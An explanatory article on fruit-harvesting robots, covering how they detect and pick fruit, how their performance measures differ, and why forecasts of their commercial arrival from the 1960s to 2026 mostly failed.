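# Why fruit-harvesting robots kept missing their predicted arrival dates

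## What a fruit-picking robot has to do

A fruit-harvesting robot finds ripe fruit on a plant, detaches each one and carries it to a container without damaging it. Engineers have built them for crops including apples, oranges, strawberries, kiwifruit, blueberries and sweet peppers. Most have one or more arms on a vehicle, cameras to find the fruit, and an end-effector (a gripper, suction cup or cutter) at the tip of each arm. As of late 2026, people still pick most fresh-market fruit by hand, though some growers now pay for robotic picking.

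Growers want the machines because a harvest needs many people for a few weeks. Washington State's apple harvest alone takes an estimated 40,000 to 50,000 seasonal workers, according to *Supplement to Adjusting to Higher Labor Costs* (Calvin, Martin and Simnitt, 2022), a set of case studies from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA). Labour costs about 30% of gross income on US fruit and nut farms, against 12% across all farms, according to Choices Magazine's *Balancing the Scales*. Growers also have to pick on time, because a delay of a few days lowers the quality of the fruit and after a long delay they can lose the whole crop, as *Mechanization Efforts in Fruit Harvesting* (Vougioukas, Karkee and colleagues, 2025) points out.

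### Mass harvesting and selective harvesting

Many crops have long been mass harvested, which means a machine removes most of the crop at once by shaking, combing or cutting, usually for processing. A combine harvester can cut a field of wheat in one pass because the grain ripens together and is hard enough to survive threshing. For many tree crops the equivalent is "shake-and-catch", in which a machine vibrates the fruit loose and catches it on a frame. This method is older than the First World War, according to Produce Blue Book's *Fast Company* (2014). It is profitable for nuts, olives, cherries and prunes but is little used for citrus, according to *Robotic mass removal of citrus fruit* by Aloisio, Kumar Mishra and colleagues (2012). Machines with rods that knock the berries off the vine harvest more than 80% of California's wine grapes. Growers of tomatoes for processing also switched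 to machines after engineering advances in the 1960s, according to *Adjusting to Higher Labor Costs* by Calvin, Martin and Simnitt (2022).

Mass harvesting requires a crop that ripens at about the same time, because the machine takes all the fruit, and a buyer who accepts some bruising. Thompson (2013) explains in *Harvesting Systems* that machines can rarely choose among fruit, so growers often have to change the crop or their methods until a single "once-over" harvest works. Bruising matters little for wine grapes, because the winery crushes them straight after harvest.

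Fresh fruit tends to fail at least one of the two conditions. Honeycrisp apples fail both because they bruise and ripen unevenly, so pickers may go through the orchard four or five times. Red Delicious apples can usually be picked in a single pass, which satisfies the first condition, but they still bruise when they fall through branches onto a frame. A strawberry plant carries ripe and unripe berries side by side, and both are soft. An orange sold fresh needs an unbroken rind, which matters much less for one that will be juiced.

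Blueberries show the divide within one crop. Growers can buy a harvester for $200,000 to $300,000 that straddles the row and dislodges the berries with rods and air. Calvin and colleagues report that it collects some immature and internally bruised berries and knocks others to the ground. It is therefore better suited to berries for processing than to berries sold fresh.

Fresh apples, strawberries and oranges need selective harvesting, which means picking individual ripe fruit and leaving the rest unharmed. Avoiding damage matters as much as picking the ripe fruit, because the fruit left behind may be next week's harvest and a tree has to bear again next year.

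### One apple, from branch to bin

*A Modular Dual-Arm Apple Harvesting Robot with Enhanced Field Performance* (Zhu, Arunachalam and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine that performs nearly the whole sequence. The team, from Michigan State University and the USDA, ran it in two Washington orchards in October 2025. Its two arms sit one above the other on a trailer behind a tractor.

The driver first stops beside a tree, and an operator adjusts the platform until the tree is within the arms' workspace. The typical fault at this stage is that some fruit is still out of reach and can't be picked, however good the rest of the machine is. In the field data for *Learning What Can Be Picked* (2026), which studied a different apple robot, a substantial portion of the detected apples were outside the arm's range.

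Then the machine has to find the apple. A fixed camera records colour and distance, a neural network marks whatever looks like an apple, and software works out where each one is. Leaves, branches, trellis wires and other apples block the camera's view (engineers call this occlusion), so the system misses some apples and gets the position of others wrong. On the team's own orchard images, the detector, after filtering, found 81% of the apples that people had marked. That figure excludes apples that nobody could see in the images.

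A human picker would now decide whether the apple is ready. *Mechanical Harvesting of Fruit* says this requires judging colour, size and maturity. A camera that sees only one side of the fruit can get these wrong. The Michigan machine doesn't check ripeness and tries to pick every apple it can reach, though its developers list picking by ripeness as future work. Picking everything may work for a variety that growers clear in one pass, but it would not work for Honeycrisp, which they pick in several passes.

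Next, the software assigns the apple to the upper or lower arm and queues the outermost fruit first, so that an arm does not hit unpicked apples on its way to deeper ones. It then calculates the joint positions. This plan accounts for the arm's own limits but not for branches, so the arm's path can run into one.

The arm travels quickly to a point 10 cm short of the apple, then switches on the suction and moves slowly forward for one second, because a fast approach could knock the apple away before the suction cup grips it. Even so, the arm sometimes hits a branch and the apple shifts from where the camera saw it.

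The robot grips the apple with a silicone suction cup, which in laboratory tests still attached when it was 1.5 cm off the apple's centre. The cup has to form an airtight seal, and a leaf caught between cup and skin can prevent that. Once attached, the cup turns 180 degrees, bending the stem until it breaks. Twisting takes much less force than pulling, but some stems still don't break, and others come out of the fruit.

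Detaching a fruit can also harm the fruit around it. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) describes a harvester whose mechanical hand hit adjacent fruit, flung fruit that it had not fully enclosed, and at times pulled hard enough to shake other fruit off the canopy.

The arm withdraws with the apple attached, and a branch may scrape the fruit off on the way out. Otherwise the arm drops the apple onto a foam-lined ramp, and conveyors carry it towards the bin. Apples can be bruised or punctured at this stage. To measure this damage separately from damage during picking, Zhu and colleagues sent hand-picked apples through the conveyors alone. After a month in cold storage, 10.4% had punctures, compared with 6.5% of hand-picked apples that never touched the machine. Each group had fewer than 200 apples, so the difference could be due to chance.

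Last, the machine fills the bin, where apples can damage each other as they land. The filler has to slow each apple, spread the fruit evenly and rise as the bin fills. The team's earlier machine, described in *Advancement and Field Evaluation of a Dual-arm Apple Harvesting Robot* (2025), slows the apples between soft foam rollers.

Losses along this route multiply. Vougioukas and colleagues write the share of fruit that a one-armed robot picks successfully as a product of five factors:

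picking efficiency = *η*p × *η*r × *η*d × *η*rt × *η*t

Here *η*p is the share of marketable fruit that the machine detects and locates, *η*r the share of those that the arm can reach, and *η*d the share of those that it detaches safely. The last two, *η*rt and *η*t, are the shares that survive the arm's retraction and the trip to the bin. If every factor is 95%, the product is only 77%. For a product of 90%, each factor would have to be about 98%. If one factor is 80% and the other four are 95%, the product is 65%. By taking extra time to retry, a machine can recover some of the fruit it failed to grip, but not the fruit it never detected.

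No orange-picking robot of the 1980s and 1990s picked more than 75 to 80% of the fruit. The University of Florida's *Evaluated Mechanical Harvesting Systems* attributes most of the loss to hidden fruit, obstructed reach and gripper failure.

### Five measures that are easy to confuse

Suppose a tree carries 100 harvestable apples. A robot attempts 60 of them, once each, and collects 48. It bruises six of the 48, and another two had blemishes before the robot arrived. Each attempt takes one arm eight seconds.

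| Measure | Definition | This tree |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt success rate | Share of picking attempts that end with the fruit collected | 48 of 60 = 80% |
| Picking efficiency | Share of the harvestable fruit on the plant that the machine removes and collects | 48 of 100 = 48% |
| Damage rate | Share of picked fruit that the machine bruises, cuts or punctures | 6 of 48 = 12.5% |
| Packout | Share of harvested fruit good enough to be sold fresh | 40 of 48 = 83% |
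| Cycle time | Seconds one arm takes for one picking attempt | 8 seconds |

This robot's developer could truthfully report 80% success even though 52 apples would still be on the tree or on the ground. At eight seconds each, the 60 attempts take eight minutes. That is 10 seconds per apple collected and 12 per apple sold fresh, not counting the time spent moving the vehicle.

Research papers often lead with the attempt success rate. The blueberry robot in *CLASP* (2026) succeeded in 23 of 25 attempts, or 92%, but each attempt was at a cluster of berries, and the figure excludes any fruit the robot did not attempt. With so few attempts, the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 75% to 98%. The kiwifruit project separately counted fruit picked, dropped and left in the canopy. Its successful pick rate was 56%, against a goal of 80%. These two percentages alone don't show that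 the blueberry robot is the better picker.

Even two versions of one robot can be hard to compare. Zhu and colleagues report 80.0% success over 1,738 arm cycles, and their previous machine scored 80.7%, but the new count is stricter, so the similar scores don't rule out progress. The older figure counted apples, so one collected on the third try was a full success, while the new figure counts every try and would score the same apple as one success in three. The new figure still leaves out apples that the robot never tried to pick.

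Cycle times can also be misleading. The same paper gives 3.65 seconds per attempt for the two arms together, from indoor runs at simulated apple positions with no fruit, and 7.53 seconds per arm in the orchard. The 21.5 seconds in *HarvestPoint-ACT* (2026), a laboratory study, is an average over successful attempts only, so it excludes time spent on failures.

Reported damage rates depend on which defects the inspector counts. The Michigan team's abstract gives bruise rates of 2.4 to 4.9%, but their cold-storage inspection also found punctures in 11.8 to 19.1% of the robot-picked apples and missing stems in about a third. Some papers include damage in their efficiency figures. *Research Directions for High-Performance Harvesting Robots* (2024), from AIFS, a research institute for AI in food systems at the University of California, Davis, counts only fruit picked without damage, which is a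 stricter measure of efficiency than one that ignores damage.

Packout is broader than damage, because fruit can also fail on colour, size or old blemishes. USDA grades give a rough idea of packout. Of 297 robot-picked apples from Michigan orchards, 271 made the top grade, Extra Fancy, 24 made Fancy, and inspectors downgraded the other two. If Fancy apples still sell fresh, nearly all of this fruit would pack out, though some at a lower price.

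### Four levels of readiness

A success rate means little without knowing where the machine earned it, and four levels cover most cases.

- **Laboratory demonstration:** the robot picks real or artificial fruit indoors. The *HarvestPoint-ACT* robot, with 88% success on a mock canopy, belongs here. Its fruit was artificial, so nobody could score it for bruises.
- **Orchard trial:** the developers run the machine on growing plants, in an orchard, field or greenhouse, to see how well it works. The Michigan apple robot had reached this level in 2025.
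- **Paid pilot:** a grower pays for a limited amount of picking but does not depend on it, and can send in a hand crew if the machine fails.
- **Commercial deployment:** growers pay for the machine and rely on it for routine harvest.

People have used the word "commercial" for all of the last three. The Michigan trials took place in "commercial orchards", where the word accurately describes only the orchards. HortiDaily's *Robot harvests autonomously first sweet peppers in the greenhouse* announced that a machine had proved itself "in a commercial greenhouse" some weeks before its developers were due to measure how often it succeeded. A company can also use the word once its first customer has paid for a fortnight of picking.

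The gap between the levels is large. In UC Davis' *Stavros Vougioukas on the Future of Farm Robotics*, Vougioukas, an agricultural engineer at Davis, said that, economics aside, some robots can pick apples and put them in a bin without damage, and that several research groups and startups had demonstrated it. He also said that a quarter-million-dollar machine that is only as fast as one or two people is not cost-effective. In November 2024, AIFS reported that almost no apples were harvested by machine and that a farmer could not simply order a robot for an apple orchard or a strawberry field.

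## The predicted dates and what happened, from the 1960s to 2026

Florida's citrus industry was testing harvesting machines by 1955, including a water cannon on wheels and baskets that lifted workers into the trees. An August 2000 Orlando Weekly article on this history also described a 1959 industry film whose narrator assured growers that the machines would improve over time but gave no year.

Engineers at the US Department of Agriculture were equally vague in the Agricultural Research Service's *Mechanizing the Harvesting and Orchard Handling of Fruits* (1964). Growers already used shakers on prunes, cherries and blueberries, but the engineers admitted that the equipment was "not entirely satisfactory" for fruit sold fresh. They felt this limitation would "eventually yield to research".

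The idea of picking citrus with a robot also dates from the 1960s. Later reviews usually credit it to two engineers, C. E. Schertz and G. K. Brown. They seem not to have said when such a machine would be ready. When Schertz and Brown (1965) published *Research on: Mechanization of Citrus Harvesting*, the University of California was still studying where the fruit hangs, using a three-dimensional model of half an orange tree. Brown is apparently the Galen Brown who was still making forecasts in 2000.

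### Forecasts with dates, 1969 to 1978

Forecasts with deadlines followed the 1964 end of the Bracero programme, which had brought Mexican workers to US farms on temporary contracts. Without it, farm wages rose and more money went into labour-saving machines. Philip Martin, an agricultural economist at the University of California, Davis, recalls one such forecast in a 2024 report for the Center for Immigration Studies, a think tank that favours lower immigration. In a three-volume study for the US Department of Labor, researchers concluded that most of the new machines would succeed and that farms would need no seasonal workers within a decade. They urged the government to train farm workers for other jobs.

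The first volume, Rossmiller and Cargill's *Fruit and vegetable harvest mechanization* (1969), grew out of a seminar in December 1968. Martin dates the study to 1970, so its deadline was about 1980. That year, Florida's citrus harvest alone needed 35,000 people at its peak, according to the University of Florida's agricultural institute (UF/IFAS). Martin is paraphrasing, though, and the original wording may have been more careful.

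A narrower forecast from 1969 was more accurate. In *Tree Fruit and Grape Harvest Mechanization Progress and Problems*, Fridley, an engineer at Davis, expected machine harvesting of clingstone peaches, apricots and grapes to be commonplace "soon". He limited the shake-and-catch method to fruit for processing and fruit that can withstand impact. He was right about California's wine grapes but wrong about peaches and apricots. In 2000 the engineers Yoav Sarig, James Thompson and Galen Brown wrote, in another paper for the Center for Immigration Studies, that machines picked only a small percentage of California's processing peaches and very few apricots.

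L. S. Fife, an economist at the machinery maker International Harvester, predicted that crops unsuited to machines would become "delicacies obtainable only at high cost through scarce hand labor". The page of Time's *Agriculture* that quotes him is undated, but it gives 1966 sales figures, so 1967 is a fair guess. Strawberries are the obvious test of his prediction, because people still pick them by hand. Martin reports that berries are now the highest-value fresh produce in US supermarkets, and that strawberries make up over half of the $8 billion consumers spend on berries each year.

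*Labor's Dwindling Harvest* (Barnett, Bertolucci and colleagues, 1978), a study of 13 fruit and vegetable crops by Californian researchers, made the most exact forecast of the period. It projected that machines would eliminate at least 38,126 peak harvest jobs by 1982 and at most 128,176 by 1987. The average job lasted six weeks. It is unclear whether even the lower figure came true. Sarig, Thompson and Brown say that predictions of a steady spread of machines "did not materialize", because growers had enough workers from 1980 to 1995 and were not forced to change.

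### The 1982 assessment for NASA

In October 1982, James Wilhelm of SRI International, a research institute in Menlo Park, California, considered whether NASA's work on robot arms and vision could lead to a citrus harvester. Unusually, his report, *Preliminary Technology Utilization Assessment of the Robotic Fruit Harvester* (Wilhelm, 1982), separates what the industry expected from what the technology could do.

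In 1979, machines harvested all US almonds and walnuts and 85% of tart cherries, but only 5% of apples, 1% of early and mid-season oranges, and no lemons, limes, grapefruit or Valencia oranges. Shaking damaged citrus trees and fruit, and some trees carried blossom and immature fruit alongside the ripe crop. Wilhelm thought research had slowed since the early 1970s because the problem had proved "extremely recalcitrant". He estimated that labour for the 1979 citrus harvest cost more than $600 million, so the possible savings were still large.

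Wilhelm listed six interviewees: two managers from the growers' cooperative Sunkist, a consultant at the machinery maker FMC, an engineer from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the head of agricultural engineering at Davis, and Galen Brown, by then a research leader at the USDA. Wilhelm concluded that the citrus industry "seems to be confident that mechanical harvesting will come in time". Six people are a small sample of an industry's opinion, and most of them had a professional interest in the machine.

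The Jet Propulsion Laboratory listed what the robot should do. It would pick oranges one at a time from half of each tree, by day or night and in the rain, and recover from most errors by itself. One arm would clip the fruit while another moved branches aside. With a simple change of software or sensors, the same machine would pick other fruit. The assessment then scored 23 functions that such a robot needed.

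| Score | Meaning | Functions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Available off the shelf | Vehicle, power, support modules, handling of picked fruit, cameras, processors |
| 4 | Available, but custom-made or expensive | Dexterous arm; protection of the camera from the weather (entered as "4?") |
| 3 | Works reliably in the laboratory | None |
| 2 | Limited laboratory demonstrations | Hand-eye coordination, obstacle detection, autonomous guidance, arms working together, recovery from foreseen errors, tracking the state of the task, control based on that state |
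| 1 | Related preliminary research only | Fruit recognition and ranging, telling trees from fruit, collision avoidance, path planning, sensing for gentle handling, camera calibration, real-time geometric modelling, robust overall design |
| 0 | Not yet investigated | None |

Fifteen of the 23 functions scored 1 or 2. An engineer could buy the vehicle, the computer and, at high cost, the arm, but nobody could make them find and reach an orange reliably, even indoors. Several of the low scores match faults in the Michigan apple robot of 2025, which missed hidden fruit and planned its arm movements without accounting for branches.

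Wilhelm did not use the scores to predict a date. He sensibly recommended a small laboratory demonstration with an ordinary robot arm, and only then cost targets and a survey of growers' interest. As a forecast, "in time" can never turn out wrong because it has no deadline.

### Florida's oranges, 1983 to 2000

A year later, two organisations in Florida did give a date. Martin Marietta, a defence and aerospace company, and the University of Florida were adapting missile-targeting technology to find oranges. On 18 October 1983, The Christian Science Monitor's *Scientists foresee robots picking Florida oranges within 10 years* reported their projection that robots could be replacing pickers by the early 1990s.

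The researchers' predictions were more cautious than the headline. Edward Tutle, who managed technology transfer at Martin Marietta, said a first machine could be ready for testing within two years but doubted it would be common in the groves before the 1990s. Gerald Isaacs, who chaired the university's agricultural engineering department, estimated five or ten years "before you see anything in the grove".

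Martin Marietta did get a patent in August 1985, within Tutle's two years. *Robotic fruit harvester* (Tutle, 1985) describes a housing that the machine places against the tree, with lights and a 256-by-256-pixel camera at its centre. The patent doesn't show that a working machine was ready for testing.

Isaacs's forecast came true in the literal sense that his own university put a robot in a grove. R. C. Harrell, whom UF/IFAS's *Mechanical Harvesting* calls a world pioneer, was the first to use colour vision on a fruit-picking robot. He wrote software to tell oranges from their surroundings in natural light, built an end-effector and fitted out a mobile laboratory to test the parts on real trees. Researchers in Spain and France followed in the 1990s, but neither their robots nor Harrell's replaced human pickers.

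By the mid-1990s the ten-year forecast had failed. *A Review of Citrus Harvesting in Florida* reports that in 1995, 20,000 to 35,000 people still picked the state's citrus from ladders, and 35 years of research had produced no feasible machine to replace them. But it also says engineers knew enough to mechanise a significant portion of the harvest if labour ran short or became too expensive.

The Florida Department of Citrus started a new programme in 1995, this time mostly to develop shakers for oranges grown for juice. In August 2000 Galen Brown, by then an official there, told Orlando Weekly that within five years machines would harvest the groves at 1,000 trees an hour. He said that within ten years growers would save $200 million a year in labour. The department was reviewing half a dozen designs, one of which blasted the trees with 100-mile-an-hour wind.

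Shaking oranges loose for juice should have been much easier than picking them one by one, but machines harvested only about 7% of Florida's crop at one point later that decade and less than 2% four years after that, according to AndNowUKnow's *Robotic Citrus Harvester Could Drastically Reduce Production Costs*. In the 2011–12 season they covered 9,400 acres. Orlando Weekly had put the state's groves at more than 600,000 acres in 2000. Growers had always feared that shaking would harm the trees, and the risk looked worse when the trees were weakened by citrus greening, a bacterial disease.

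Brown was far more cautious about robots in the same year. In their Center for Immigration Studies paper, Brown, Sarig and Thompson called robotic harvesting "still far from being feasible", because it cost more than conventional harvesting and left 20 to 30% of the crop behind. They wrote that, except for cranberries, machines were unlikely to harvest fresh-market fruit commercially in the near future without a drastic change. This was one of the best forecasts of the period, although one of the three also made one of the worst.

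### A potted orange tree, about 2007

Robots still could not match hand pickers in 2005. *A prototype of an orange picking robot*, from that year, reports 8.7 seconds per orange, compared with an earlier figure of 6. The robot's developers acknowledged that it could not yet replace people. About two years later, California's citrus growers expected robots in their groves within four years.

The Citrus Research Board, an industry body, was developing a harvester with Vision Robotics, a San Diego company. The main account is an undated article in The Produce News, *With labor at a premium, robotic fruit picker shows promise*. In it, Derek Morikawa, the president of Vision Robotics, says the harvester is at least 48 months away but could still be ready for the 2011 harvest. That timeline places the article in 2007, most likely in the summer, since it describes a test in mid-June.

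Under the plan, a "scout" would drive through the grove, photograph each tree and build a three-dimensional map of its fruit. Up to two weeks later, a second machine, the harvester, would use the map to pick the fruit. Ted Batkin, the board's president, said the software could allow for fruit growing in the meantime and for branches rising as the robot removed their fruit.

Until that June, the partners had worked entirely in computer simulation. In the test, a robotic arm photographed the fruit on a potted citrus tree and a computer turned the pictures into a picking plan, but the account doesn't mention any fruit being picked. Batkin called the test a "critical control point" and said the idea had become "extremely realistic".

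Batkin counted about 20 steps in the project and said the team was on step seven or eight. He expected steps eight to 18 to go "very rapidly" because they were mostly mechanical engineering. He expected the scout to be ready for commercial production in 18 to 24 months and the harvester within another 12, in time for the 2010 or 2011 crop. Morikawa's estimate of 48 months or more was at least a year longer. He also thought that a grape-pruning robot using much of the same technology could be at work within 24 months, and that growers could use the scout to estimate their crops by the 2009 season.

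The backers spent the first year on a cost analysis, before paying for any software, and concluded that the harvester would be worthwhile per bin of fruit if the pair of machines cost $350,000. By 2007 higher steel prices had raised the price to about $400,000. The analysis also had to assume how fast the machine would pick and how much fruit it would leave behind, because nobody had built one to measure.

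About $700,000 had gone into the project, including nearly $300,000 from Washington's apple industry, and the backers had set aside another $500,000. Batkin said they would need roughly $5 million more in private donations, partly to build up to 20 harvesters. At first, the robots would have picked only the top of each tree, so growers would still have needed people to pick the lower part.

No such harvester was working in the groves for the 2010 or 2011 crop, so Batkin's forecast failed. Morikawa's is harder to judge because "at least 48 months" gives only an earliest date.

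Others were optimistic as those dates arrived. In June 2010 Wallace Huffman, an economist at Iowa State University, wrote that he was surprised by the considerable progress on harvesters for fresh sweet cherries, apples and berries. He expected commercial sales "in the next few years", according to the abstract of *The Status of Labor-Saving Mechanization in Fruits and Vegetables*. He was wrong about apples, and the blueberry harvesters on sale are still better suited to fruit for processing than to fruit sold fresh.

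### The start-up years, 2013 to 2026

From about 2013 most of the dates came from companies that needed investors and customers. Harvest CROO, a Florida company founded in 2013 by the strawberry grower Gary Wishnatzki and the robot designer Bob Pitzer, projected that its picker would be "in widespread use by 2020". The source, Florida Trend's *Strawberry boss*, is undated but probably from 2018, because the two men had worked together for five years when it was written.

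The robot found and picked just over half of the ripe berries, while human crews pick 60 to 90%, according to the World Economic Forum's *There's one thing robots can't do as well as humans*. Accounts of its planned output varied, from eight acres a day in Florida Trend to 30 in the World Economic Forum article. Pitzer was still confident that growers would use the machines widely within a few years.

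This had not happened by the end of 2020. *Robotic strawberry harvest is promising but will need improved technology* (Delbridge, 2021) concluded that such robots were not yet economically viable. Its full title also lists "higher wages" as a condition. Agrobot, a rival strawberry-robot company, was competing in 2018 to be the first with a fully tested machine, but the World Economic Forum article gives no deadline for it.

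Abundant Robotics was the leading company in apple harvesting. It was a spin-out of SRI International, which had written the 1982 assessment. Capital Press' *Robotic breakthrough* (April 2019) reported that Abundant was carrying out "the world's first commercial robotic harvest" with a vacuum-armed robot at an orchard in New Zealand. Dan Steere, the chief executive, predicted that robotic harvesting would become the norm over the next ten years, as combines had for wheat. Ines Hanrahan, who runs the Washington Tree Fruit Research Commission, said that "it seems like we are finally there". Her commission had given Abundant $550,000 in grants.

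The evidence for calling the harvest commercial was thin, and the harvest looks closer to a paid pilot than to one in which the grower relied on the robot. Steere would not say how much fruit the robot picked, only that it was more than a small trial. The robot was filling 10 to 20 bins in 24 hours, against a target of 30 to 40. The orchard belonged to T&G, whose parent company had invested in Abundant two years earlier, according to FreshFruitPortal's *Abundant's autonomous robotic apple harvester set for first commercial U.S. deployment*.

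Steere planned to pick for several Washington companies that autumn and for more in 2020. Abundant closed in 2021. His forecast for the industry runs until 2029, so it could still come true, but little has happened since 2019 to make that look likely.

Washington State University was also testing a 12-armed apple picker. Manoj Karkee, an engineer there, expected the technology to reach the market within three years, according to Valley News. The article's date is uncertain, but a copy elsewhere is from February 2019, so he probably meant 2022. A 2025 review from Washington State University still described prototypes as "limited by speed, reliability, and cost".

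In 2019 Avi Kahani, who owned the Israeli company FFRobotics, planned demonstrations to attract buyers but refused to say when his apple picker would be ready for market. In 2024 the company, by then called Fresh Fruit Robotics, was operating in Israel and raising money. Tevel, another Israeli company, picks fruit with tethered drones. It ran trials in Washington in 2022 and 2023, then concentrated on Europe and South America, where it said it had paying customers.

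That left advanced.farm, of Davis, California, as the only company picking apples by robot in Washington in 2024. (The report by the trade journalist Ross Courtney is undated but refers to the 2025 harvest as upcoming.) In the 2024 Gala harvest, the company's robot collected 30% of the available fruit and damaged 12% of what it picked. Kyle Cobb, the company's president, was aiming for commercial adoption by 2027.

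Cobb said the company needed another $10 million to put 20 commercial machines in orchards by the deadline. Jeff Cleveringa, a grower who had hosted the robot for several years and watched it improve, called the target "within reason". His opinion is more useful than Cobb's because he had no machine to sell. The company closed in 2025.

AgriDynamics Robotics, the newest candidate, showed a prototype apple harvester in Yakima, Washington, in October 2026. *Robots are coming to Washington's apple orchards* (Clarridge, 2026) reports that each arm takes three to four seconds per apple in testing. Seven years after her remark about Abundant, Hanrahan said that a machine that had not been through a Washington growing season "isn't ready for one". The company plans to refine the prototype at a test site due to open in spring 2027, and the article gives no date for sales.

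### The forecasts side by side

"About" marks a year that rests on internal evidence or on a copy of the article.

| Made in | Forecaster | What was promised | By when | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969–70 | Researchers for the US Department of Labor | No need for seasonal farm workers | About 1980 | Missed |
| 1969 | Robert Fridley, engineer | Machine harvesting commonplace for processing peaches, apricots and grapes | "Soon" | Right for wine grapes, wrong for the other two |
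| 1978 | Barnett and colleagues, rural researchers | At least 38,126 peak harvest jobs gone in California, rising to at most 128,176 | 1982 and 1987 | Unclear |
| 1982 | Citrus industry, as reported by SRI | Mechanical citrus harvesting | "In time" | Too vague to score |
| 1983 | University of Florida and Martin Marietta researchers | Robots replacing orange pickers | Early 1990s | Missed |
| 2000 | Galen Brown, citrus official | Machines harvesting Florida's groves; $200 million a year saved | 2005; 2010 | Missed: under 2% of the crop around 2012 |
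| 2000 | Sarig, Thompson and Brown, engineers | Fresh-market fruit still picked by hand | "Near future" | Right |
| About 2007 | Ted Batkin, Citrus Research Board | Robotic harvesters in orange groves | 2010 or 2011 crop | Missed |
| 2010 | Wallace Huffman, economist | Sales of harvesters for fresh cherries, apples and berries | "Next few years" | Missed for apples |
| About 2018 | Harvest CROO, developer | Strawberry robot in widespread use | 2020 | Missed |
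| About 2019 | Manoj Karkee, engineer | Twelve-armed apple picker on the market | About 2022 | Missed |
| 2019 | Dan Steere, Abundant Robotics | Robotic apple harvesting the norm | 2029 | Open; his company closed in 2021 |
| 2024 | Kyle Cobb, advanced.farm | Commercial adoption of its apple robot | 2027 | Company closed in 2025 |
| 2024 | Philip Martin, economist | Most US strawberries still picked by hand | About 2034 | Open; right so far |

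Seven of these forecasts predicted that machines would be at work or on sale, or that pickers would no longer be needed, by a time that has now passed. All seven were wrong, though Huffman's is certain to have been wrong only for apples. The one cautious forecast old enough to judge was right.

A random sample of predictions would give a less lopsided score, because bold dates make headlines and are easy to check later, while researchers who say "not for a long time" rarely get into print. In 1983 the newspaper put the ten-year figure in its headline and Tutle's doubts further down. According to Xu in the undated article *Is Your Apple Orchard Robot Ready?*, estimates for apple robots in the Abundant years ranged from one or two years to 10 or 20, so collecting only the shortest ones would make the whole field look foolish.

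Looking only at fresh fruit also leaves out most of the successes. Sarig, Thompson and Brown report that tart cherries and prunes, both grown for processing, went from under 10% machine-harvested to more than 80% within six to eight years of the end of the Bracero programme. A 1964 forecast of that change would have been correct. Some pessimistic forecasts were also wrong. Martin recalls testimony to Congress that ketchup would become a luxury without Mexican workers. Shortly afterwards, machines took over the harvest of processing tomatoes.

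Companies that closed are easier to score than those still operating, because a closure is a clear failure, while a firm with a few paying customers could be counted as a success or a failure. American sources also dominate the list, although Japanese engineers were working on a tomato picker and French engineers on an apple picker as early as 1983. The table also leaves out developers who never committed to a date, such as Kahani.

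## Finding ripe fruit among leaves and changing light

In the 1982 assessment for NASA, fruit recognition scored only 1 out of 5. Software can now find almost every apple in plain view in a photograph. Orchard robots still miss a lot of fruit, partly because leaves hide it and partly because an arm needs much more information about an apple than its presence in the picture.

### From a picture to a picking point

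The software first detects the fruit, usually by drawing a box around each one in a colour image. Many systems then segment the image, marking the exact pixels that belong to the fruit so that leaves inside the box do not distort later steps.

The robot also has to locate the fruit in three dimensions, because a box around it in a flat picture doesn't show how far the arm must reach. It can use two cameras side by side and calculate distance from the difference between their images, or use a time-of-flight camera, which measures how long its own infrared light takes to return. If the crop ripens unevenly, the software also has to assess ripeness, normally from colour.

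How hard it is to find the gripping point depends on the end-effector. The suction cup on the Michigan apple robot needs only the position of the apple's centre, which Zhu and colleagues count among its advantages. A robot that cuts the stem has to distinguish it from other thin, green parts of the plant. The stem can also be out of reach even when the fruit is visible. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination*, a thesis completed in 2019, shows a kiwifruit whose stem sat behind a branch, where the robot's stem-pushing finger could not reach it.

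The robot also needs a map of what to avoid. Zhu and colleagues want future software to distinguish trunks, trellis wires and stakes from leaves and flexible shoots, which an arm can push through. Neighbouring fruit are obstacles too. In *UNCLE-Grasp*, Mansour, Abouzeid and colleagues (2026) tested a strawberry-picking arm with no leaves in the way. When its planner took account of the other berries, successful grasps rose from 72% to 90% and the rate of hitting obstacles fell from 43% to 14%.

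### From colour filters to general-purpose models

Schertz and Brown suggested in the 1960s that a machine could tell fruit from leaves by the light they reflect. Most robots of the 1980s worked this way. Engineers put a coloured filter in front of a black-and-white camera so that ripe fruit looked brighter than the leaves, or they used a colour camera and counted any pixel above a certain redness as fruit. Both methods were simple enough for the computers of the time and found about 75% of the fruit. They suited oranges and red apples but not green apples, and a threshold that worked in the morning could fail in the afternoon as the light changed.

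Over the next two decades engineers added hand-designed features, such as round outlines and surface texture. Some replaced the camera with a laser rangefinder, which measures shape rather than colour. One such system detected 80 to 90% of citrus fruit. Pairs of cameras made distance measurements more reliable, and by 2015 one pair could recognise over 89% of ripe apples and locate them to within 2 cm. But somebody had to write the rules for each crop, and a leaf across an apple breaks the round outline that the rules depend on.

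Deep neural networks learn features from labelled pictures, so developers no longer had to write rules. In *DeepFruits*, Sa, Ge and colleagues (2016) took an existing network for detecting everyday objects and retrained it on colour and near-infrared images of fruit. Scores rose quickly. *An improved YOLOv7 model based on Swin Transformer and Trident Pyramid Networks*, a paper on tomato detection, cites a similar network that reached an F1 score of 90% on mangoes and apples in orchards. (F1 combines the share of real fruit that the detector finds with the share of its detections that are real.) *Fig-YOLO* cites a later detector that scored 98% on a set of 8,000 images of eight kinds of fruit. Developers still needed many labelled images for each crop, though, and the networks drew boxes around fruit in a picture without giving its position in the tree.

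By 2025 engineers could start from a general-purpose model. The Michigan robot uses Grounding-DINO, which finds objects the user names, in this case "apple". With no extra training it scored 0.75 on the team's orchard images. Training on a large set of fruit pictures raised the score to 0.87, and training on just 139 of the team's own images raised it to 0.95. A second model then outlines each apple about as accurately as the larger model the team used as a reference, and its main step takes about 14 milliseconds per image, compared with 467 for the larger model.

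These models greatly reduce the labelling work, but they still fail when leaves or wires cover almost all of an apple. Sometimes too little of the surface is visible for the software to measure the apple's distance, and sometimes the software calculates a position well away from the apple's centre.

### Why a 95% detector doesn't find 95% of the fruit

The Michigan detector's 0.95 is a mean average precision, which summarises its performance over the whole range of settings, from cautious to permissive. In the orchard, a robot has to run at one setting. At the one Zhu and colleagues chose, 97% of the boxes contained a real apple, and the detection rate was the 81% given earlier. The robot gets more than one chance to find an apple, because it takes a new image after each pick, and removing one apple may uncover another.

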